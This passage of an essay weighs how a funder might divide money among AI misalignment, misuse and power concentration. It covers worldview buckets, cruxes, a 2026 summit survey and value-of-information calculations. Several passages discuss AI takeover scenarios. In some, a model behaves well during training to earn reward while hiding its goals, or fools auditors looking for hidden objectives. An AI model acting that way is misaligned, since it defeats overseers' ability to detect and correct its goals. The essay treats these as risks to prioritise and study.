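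Sempere starts from the idea that a funder's choices reveal how much it values one kind of good compared with another. He calls his two areas green and red. If the funder chooses 10 units of green over 2 of red, and 3 units of red over 5 of green, a unit of green must be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of red. If the opportunities are different the next year but the budgets stay the same, the funder's choices may imply a range that doesn't overlap with the first.

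Suppose a funder gives $10 million a year to misalignment and $10 million to power concentration. In a good year, an area has enough strong projects to produce 3 units of good per $1 million, and in a poor year it produces 1. The areas alternate, so one has a good year while the other has a poor one. These figures are invented.

| Area | Good per $1 million, year 1 | Good per $1 million, year 2 | Two-year total with $10 million a year | Two-year total if all $20 million goes to the area having its good year |
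|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 3 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Power concentration | 1 | 3 | 40 | 60 |

In year 1, the last $1 million spent on power concentration buys 1 unit of progress, but it could have bought 3 units on misalignment. Spending it on power concentration makes sense only if a unit of progress there is worth at least three units on misalignment. In year 2, the same budget makes sense only if a unit of progress on misalignment is worth at least three units on power concentration.

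Moving the money would give each area 60 units instead of 40, which is a Pareto improvement. This makes the argument hard to reject, because even a funder who thinks the two kinds of progress can't be compared should want more of both.

But the size of the gain depends on constant returns. On Karnofsky's curve, doubling one year's spending in an area produces only about 23% more good, so giving everything to the area in its good year would be worse than the fixed split. The best plan would give that area about $16.6 million and the other $3.4 million, which would leave each area only about 5% better off over the two years. So fixed shares waste less when returns diminish steeply enough to make splitting attractive.

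A funder also has to recognise a good year, which Sempere acknowledges is difficult. He considers methods for estimating the value of grants fairly advanced in global health, at an early stage in animal welfare, and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He recommends paying for better methods, which he thinks would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million.

### Saving, trading and steady budgets

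The simplest solution is to let managers move money between years. A funder with only one worldview would have the same problem if it had to spend a fixed amount every year. If the power-concentration manager saves the first year's $10 million and spends $20 million in the second, that area gets its 60 units without any trade. If every manager evens out returns across years, the implied exchange rate between the areas stops changing.

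Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed for this, since each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. Sempere quotes that passage as a sign that the organisation was inconsistent in the way he describes. But separate standards don't cause the inconsistency by themselves, because the implied exchange rate changes only if the standards shift relative to each other from year to year.

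The misalignment manager's good year comes first, so they have to borrow for it instead of saving. A $10 million loan from the power-concentration manager, repaid the next year, would give both areas 60 units. But suppose the misalignment manager becomes more alarmed every year, keeps borrowing, and promises to repay once the danger has passed. That would undermine one purpose of separate buckets, which is to protect the other areas in case that manager is badly wrong. The managers could agree in advance that certain findings would trigger repayment, but they would have to work out which ones.

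Kaczmarek and colleagues want to keep the idea of splitting by credence but accept that a rigid split can waste money. For example, a donor torn between favouring and opposing more births might fund fertility and contraception programmes that cancel each other out, like the rival campaigns over a central AI project. They therefore let their representatives make deals.

Karnofsky defended steady budgets on practical grounds. They help specialists plan, and they spare the organisation from comparing every grant with every possible grant in other fields. Such comparisons are difficult because the people who know most about one field often know little about the others. When a budget had to change, he preferred to spread the change over several years.

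Unsteady funding can also lower the return in good years. If a field's budget swings between $20 million and nothing, researchers may leave in the year without funding and be unavailable in the next good year. In the invented example, if this lowered the good-year return from 3 units per $1 million to 2, each area would get 40 units, the same as under the fixed split.

Sempere accepts that trade between buckets would remove the waste, but objects that the resulting exchange rates would be "dangling", because they would depend on each side's bargaining position, skill and stubbornness. In the example, the misalignment manager could borrow $10 million in year 1 and insist on repaying only $5 million. Misalignment would then get 65 units and power concentration 45, both more than the 40 each would get without trading. Both gain from any repayment between about 33 cents and $3 for each dollar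 lent.

A bargaining formula could give a single price within that range, but someone still has to choose the formula and the disagreement point. Sempere suspects that a funder would often do better to decide directly how much it values progress in each area and act on that.

Some defenders of buckets reply that there may be no answer to find. One person can be drawn to several value systems, and introspection may never produce a single exchange rate between them. In that case, the funder's decisions are more like the results of a vote, which don't have to maximise any one set of values.

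That is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't justify turning down a deal that every value system prefers. Sempere makes the same point about moral parliaments. The reply is also weaker for a funder whose doubts about AI are mostly factual, because that funder has a single goal and needs no exchange rate between goals.

### Redrawing the worldviews

Chappell supports buckets, but thinks Open Philanthropy's original three were the wrong ones. They depended on whether animals matter and whether future people matter, and he doesn't find either question especially uncertain. He also thinks a worldview concerned only with humans in the near term doesn't explain well why global health deserves support. Giving anaesthetic to human foetuses would fit that worldview, but he thinks it belongs with animal welfare, presumably because its only purpose is to prevent suffering.

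Chappell would instead have one bucket for reducing suffering, one for reliably increasing what humanity can do, and one for long shots with very large potential benefits. How to divide money among these buckets depends on how far to trust estimates for speculative projects, and on how much value to add for the wider benefits of making people healthier and more capable. Chappell considers these largely factual questions.

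Drawing the buckets differently can change which grants are made. One critic argued that funding a bucket for increasing human capacity would favour people with the best prospects over the very poorest, and would put more money into education. Chappell replied that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that doing so might still be the better choice, and he did not object to spending more on education.

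Under Chappell's scheme, misalignment, misuse and power concentration would mostly share the bucket for long shots. He would add a bucket only if a deeper principle were at stake, and would otherwise let causes compete within the same one. By that rule, the three AI risks probably don't need separate buckets, because people who rank them differently often want the same outcome.

His question about speculative estimates could also be used to divide the work within each risk. He already considers pandemic preparedness an intermediate case, more dependable than AI risk work but lower in expected value. The table extends the idea to examples from all three risks.

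| Risk | More dependable work | Long shots |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Monitoring today's models for dangerous actions | Controlling systems far more capable than people |
| Misuse | Defending against current cyberattacks | Preparing for weapons that nobody has yet built |
| Power concentration | Protecting whistleblowers | Preventing a coup by AI systems with secret loyalties |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the funder puts $60 million into dependable work and $40 million into long shots. The manager for dependable work spends 70% on misuse, which has already caused a lot of documented harm, 20% on misalignment and 10% on power concentration. The manager for long shots spends 10% on misuse, 60% on misalignment and 30% on power concentration. In total, misuse gets $46 million, misalignment $36 million and power concentration $18 million. Misuse gets the most money, even though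 nobody has asked which risk is the most important.

If the questions that separate Chappell's buckets are factual, a funder could use an expected-value calculation instead. Chappell keeps the buckets, arguing that people are too unreliable to do such calculations well and that a diverse set of grants guards against their mistakes.

A funder could instead divide the money by values. One bucket might be based on the view that extinction is far worse than anything else, and another on the view that a lasting dictatorship is equally bad. The managers of both could fund work on any of the three risks, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders supported projects outside their tracks. This division would also adapt better when a risk shrinks. If new laws removed most of the danger of power concentration, a manager with $20 million reserved for that risk would have to spend it on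 minor projects or leave it unspent, while a manager whose bucket was based on the second view could look for other threats to freedom, including misaligned AI.

### The most damaging version

The problem of what credence means is the most serious, because the answers to the other objections depend on it. Weighting by credence makes the number of buckets irrelevant only if the credences are meaningful. Managers can solve Sempere's problem by saving and trading, but someone first has to decide how much money each manager starts with. Redrawing the worldviews doesn't avoid the problem, since the new ones need weights too.

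A funder can make the split less arbitrary by estimating the chances of specific AI risks, such as a novice using AI to start a pandemic. But the weights also depend on values and methods, which may leave the funder unable to explain why a worldview deserves 30% rather than 20% or 40%. With a budget of $100 million, the difference between 20% and 40% is $20 million in grants.

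## The objection that a split hides the question that should decide it

A funder who can't explain why a worldview deserves 30% might do better to investigate the disagreement behind the number. People who rank misalignment, misuse and power concentration differently mostly disagree about factual questions, such as whether developers can reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. According to this objection, dividing the money lets people stop trying to answer these questions.

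Suppose the invented funder thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, the right weights are 80 for misalignment, 12 for misuse and 8 for power concentration. If it is easy, they are 20, 48 and 32. The funder's existing weights of 50, 30 and 20 are the averages of these, but they are wrong in both cases. Someone who read only the final budget could not tell how much it depended on whether alignment is hard. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change which option someone prefers.

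The funder's staff may also lose interest in which worldview is best once they have divided the money. Each manager has a budget to spend and might lose part of it if evidence favoured another worldview. Karnofsky's defence of worldview diversification is open to this objection because he thought better reasoning about existing information might show which worldview was best, and if so, that reasoning is worth paying for.

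### How much of the disagreement is about facts

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied arguments about AI from hundreds of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break each argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. They found more than 7,500 pairs of incompatible conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

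The root of each disagreement was the part that would remain if the two people settled everything else. On average, 40.1% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts and 19.0% were claims about the present. Only 11.1% concerned values, and the rest were about definitions. Values played a much larger part in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about what makes a relationship worth having.

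This supports the objection, but the guests weren't choosing among the three AI risks. Two of them, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, reach opposite conclusions about the danger although both treat human extinction as unacceptable. People who disagree in this way have little reason to discuss whether a lasting dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

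### The main cruxes

Five questions account for much of the disagreement about how to divide money among the three risks.

| Crux | Facts or values? | How the answer would move money |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Facts | If hard, towards misalignment; if easy, towards the other two |
| When will powerful AI arrive? | Facts | If soon, towards misalignment, provided that alignment needs years of work |
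| Can defence keep up with attack? | Facts | If not, towards misuse |
| How likely is a small group to seize power? | Facts | If likely, towards power concentration |
| Would lasting human autocracy be better or worse than rule by misaligned AI? | Both | If worse, towards power concentration; if better, towards misalignment |

The difficulty of alignment affects all three risks, since obedient AI would also serve terrorists and would-be dictators. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, count both groups' use of AI as misuse. They think developers could in principle align AI without making it easier to misuse, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly make it easier.

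Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned system would try to take over. They suggest that extreme power might not serve its goals much better than moderate power, or that the system might act on competing habits rather than pursue any goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system could take power without sacrificing much, and that any system able to plan would recognize how useful power is. They consider the argument for expecting a takeover credible but not established, and think that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

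Forecasters already revise their estimates of when powerful AI will arrive in response to evidence. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated a forecasting model it had published three months earlier, adding results from new AI models and adopting a newer version of a test that measures how long a task AI can complete. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

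Some of the disagreement about dates comes from the wording of the question. 80,000 Hours reports that AI researchers in one survey gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the survey's estimate for full automation of all occupations was 2116.

People who expect powerful AI soon can still disagree about what it will do. The policy writer Dean Ball puts the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within 20 years at 80–90%, but rogue AI isn't his main concern. He thinks it would take decades to connect AI to the physical economy, and that a power-seeking system would probably create a lot of economic value instead of staging an uprising. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that he expects AI takeover and human extinction by default. He thinks superintelligent systems could control robots, and that whoever built a robot economy first would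 gain huge economic and military advantages. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how quickly AI could build and run factories.

For misuse, much depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. Both could be right about different attacks. Filters can improve after a scam succeeds, but Amodei expects a defence against an engineered virus to take years. Researchers can test parts of this question, such as whether AI helps novices with laboratory work and how long it takes to develop a treatment.

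The chance that a small group seizes power depends partly on whether one developer can get far ahead. 80,000 Hours thinks this could happen if AI that improves AI sets off runaway progress, but that progress might stall and let competitors catch up. The chance also depends on how well institutions can resist a takeover. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, though elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that this record is very reassuring, because existing checks on power developed over centuries to work at human speed and a large AI workforce might bypass them.

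### What people at a 2026 summit thought

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

Respondents to the survey said whether people working on these threats should direct more or fewer resources to various areas "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

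Views on misalignment spending varied with when people expected AGI, which the survey defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. This suggests that some people's priorities depend on a factual question, when AGI will arrive. One plausible reason is that a short timeline leaves less time to solve alignment. But people with short timelines may differ in other ways too, and the survey didn't test whether changing someone's forecast would change their priorities.

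Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going. In memos written for the summit, some suggested that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

One critic made three objections to the survey:

- The organisers had invited people who mostly shared a particular outlook, which the critic thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety.
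- Widely read memos on the summit's reading list had promoted human takeover as a priority.
- The question was ambiguous. Some people may have asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total and therefore had to cut something.

An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people with similar views, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. The organisers had recommended some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Many people had probably answered the survey before reading any memos, though the organiser didn't have full data on this.

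These problems make the averages hard to interpret. If respondents assumed a fixed total, −0.14 might mean only that they had to cut something to fund work on human takeover. The problems affect the difference between the two timeline groups less, because both groups attended the same event and answered the same question. Even so, the attendees agreed unusually closely about timelines. Half of them put their median date for AGI between 2031 and 2036, whereas in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the answers about full automation ranged from around 2045 to beyond 2120.

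In a separate survey at the summit, MacAskill asked people where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. The 16 who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second. Biological risks came fifth, behind work on AI's effects on decision-making and on how to govern the world after AGI. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased by who chose to respond.

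A high ranking in either survey could also mean that an area is neglected rather than especially dangerous. One attendee in the larger survey wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it in the near term. The attendee worried more about authoritarian rule, which those agencies were more likely to cause.

### Human takeover or AI takeover

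*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes losing control of a misaligned superintelligence as the worst possible scenario. It compares futures by whether AI is aligned and whether "we" control it, without specifying who "we" are.

Davidson challenged that ranking in January 2025, in rough notes later republished as Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution often favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, while developers can monitor AI systems closely and reward them for being kind and honest. Davidson thinks current models already live up to human moral standards better than most people do, and he expects the same of future models.

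But an AI system that took over wouldn't be an average one, because a takeover would mean that alignment had failed. AI values could also vary more widely than human ones. Suppose three people have values that score 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, while three AI systems score 1, 7 and 10. The AI systems are better on average, but if only those scoring 4 or below would seize power, the AI ruler would score 1 and the human ruler 4.

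Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because a system's willingness to seize power depends more on whether it respects laws and accepts correction than on its ultimate goals. Developers might fail to make a system accept correction but still give it fairly good values.

People who seize power are also unlikely to be typical. Davidson expects many to be narcissistic or ruthless, and some to be vengeful or sadistic, traits he considers less likely in AI. A human ruler might make disastrous mistakes that a superintelligent system would avoid, although the ruler could take AI advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

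He gives reasons for doubt on both sides. A secure dictator would have less to gain from cruelty. Developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, which could produce systems that use the future for something people would find almost worthless.

Several commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought the second problem was decisive. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson's conclusion holds if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He expected developers to rely more on rewarding results, which he thought would make alignment much harder. In his view, the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be. If he is right, part of what looks like a question of values depends on the first crux in the table.

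Another commenter noted that systems trained by reward have often learned goals their trainers didn't intend, and saw no reason to expect such goals to resemble human ones. A third argued that a capable system would behave well during training to earn the reward, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what those goals are. The evidence that current models are kind counts for much less if future models can recognise training and plan their behaviour to suit it.

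One commenter also argued that extinction is much more likely if AI takes over than if a person does, since almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, and that survivors of a dictatorship would have a chance to change things. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, while a dictator who could replace people with AI would not, and that nobody has ever held that much power, so we can infer little from history about what such a person would do.

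An AI ruler might spare people for selfish reasons. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents an economic model in which even a superintelligence that only wants to make paperclips has reason to rule "like a rational autocrat". If the model is right, AI and human takeovers may be more alike than either side of the debate assumes.

These are mostly disputes about what each kind of ruler would do. People who agreed about that could still disagree about which ruler was worse. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of living people on average across the possible outcomes. But he argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that, on typical worldviews, learning that the true figure was 25% or 90% shouldn't change anyone's actions much, because the long-run future would be much worse either way. But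 for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the death toll could decide the question.

Values also affect estimates of how bad human rule would be. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models how the future depends on the number of people who hold power. Suppose one person in 10,000 is strongly committed to the right values and would trade with other powerholders to promote them. A group of ten randomly chosen rulers would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would have a 63% chance. This makes a coup by a small group much worse than a more gradual concentration of wealth. But "right" means the values the author would endorse after reflection, and the author's guesses for how common such people are range from one in four to one in a million.

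The comparison matters for budgets because one takeover might prevent the other. Davidson has defended the claim that work on AI-enabled coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, since so few people work on them. A critic replied that a human takeover might then be desirable. Suppose AI takeover has a 30% chance and would destroy all the value of the future, while human takeover would destroy 10% of it. A coup that eliminated the chance of AI takeover would reduce the expected loss from 30% to 10%, so preventing the coup would do harm.

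A defender answered that such coups would mostly happen where there would otherwise have been no takeover at all. If AI systems seize a country and hand it to the coup's leader as instructed, alignment has probably gone well, and AI takeover was already unlikely. If the chance of AI takeover was only 5%, the coup would raise the expected loss from 5% to 10%. So even people who agree on how bad each kind of takeover would be need to know how the two risks are linked.

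### What an answer is worth

Suppose a funder with $100 million knows that only one of two areas matters and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. The units of good done equal the square root of the millions of dollars spent in the area that matters. An even split puts $50 million there and does about 7.07 units of good. Putting everything into one area does 10 units if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, an average of 5. A funder who knew which area mattered could do 10 units for certain.

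The answer is worth up to $50 million, because a funder who paid that much would still have $50 million for the right area and do the same 7.07 units of good as before. This result doesn't depend on the square root, since $50 million in the right area does as much good as an even split of $100 million however fast returns diminish.

Real research rarely gives a certain answer. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time. Afterwards the funder has 80% credence in the area it favours and 20% in the other. With square-root returns, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the credences, 0.64 and 0.04, so the favoured area gets about $94 million and the other about $6 million. The expected good is

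0.8 × √94.1 + 0.2 × √5.9 = 8.25

With this information, a budget of about $74 million would do as much good as $100 million without it, so the study is worth about $26 million. The table gives the value of more and less reliable studies.

| How often the study is right | Share for the area it favours | Expected good from $100 million | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.07 | $0 |
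| 60% | 69% | 7.21 | $4 million |
| 70% | 84% | 7.62 | $14 million |
| 80% | 94% | 8.25 | $26 million |
| 90% | 99% | 9.06 | $39 million |
| 100% | 100% | 10.00 | $50 million |

A weak study may cost more than it is worth, and even a perfect one is worth nothing to a funder who would keep the 50/50 split regardless of the result. The most serious drawback of fixed shares is that they remove the main reason to do the research.

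The same method can put a value on knowing whether alignment is hard. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three risks will prove decisive, that all three have equal stakes, and that the weights are the credences. Without knowing whether alignment is hard, the funder can expect at most 6.16 units of good. If alignment is hard, the funder should put about 97% of the money into misalignment. If it is easy, misuse should get 62%, power concentration 27% and misalignment 11%. Knowing which is true raises the expected good to 7.12 units, so the answer is worth about $25 million, even though the funder still wouldn't know which risk will be decisive.

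In this example, whose figures are all invented, the answer changes the funder's credences a great deal. If learning that alignment was hard raised the weight for misalignment only from 50 to 55, the answer would be worth far less.

### Reasons to keep splitting

An answer is useful only if it arrives before the money is spent. Suppose the funder in the two-area example splits spending evenly while waiting, and learns the answer after spending $80 million. The right area already has $40 million. Giving it the remaining $20 million would bring it to $60 million, compared with $50 million if the even split continued. The answer is therefore worth at most $10 million, half of what remains.

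Some of the cruxes may not be settled in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and experts disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion brought little convergence. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites that conclusion. Kokotajlo updates his forecasts regularly, yet early in 2026 his 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

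The research can still be useful, since the 80% study was valuable without settling anything. But a funder can't put off every grant until the evidence is clear, and splitting the money is reasonable in the meantime.

Research can't settle the cruxes about values, such as how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with extinction. Koçak and colleagues suggest that disagreements about values call for negotiation or new ways of framing the issue. Separate buckets or a moral parliament may still be appropriate for these disagreements.

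Splitting can also produce information. A funder who supports both alignment audits and biosecurity learns something about how often models have hidden objectives and hears early about new biological threats. A funder who put everything into work on misalignment might never find out that misuse had become the larger danger.

Defenders of buckets can add that separate budgets make disagreements visible, especially if staff compare their preferred allocations, as Open Philanthropy planned. A single budget based on one person's best guess might hide those disagreements. But comparing allocations only helps if people write down their reasons as well as their percentages. Otherwise, two managers might both choose 50/30/20, one because alignment looks hard and the other because powerful AI seems close, and never discover that they disagreed.

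A funder can also decide in advance what evidence would change the shares. The invented funder might move $20 million from misalignment to the other two risks if, by a set date, independent auditors had repeatedly failed to find hidden objectives in models that earlier methods had flagged as suspicious. The managers would first have to agree that this was a fair test. The misalignment manager might reasonably ask for a stronger one, because a system that had learned to fool auditors would also pass. Arguing about the test would at least direct their attention to the question that should decide the split.

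Open Philanthropy proposed funding research on its own choice of worldviews, so it didn't treat a split as a reason to stop investigating that choice. A funder who divides money among the three AI risks could do the same, but would probably need to set the research money aside first, because each area's manager has a reason to pay for studies likely to favour that area and little reason to pay for one that might shrink it.
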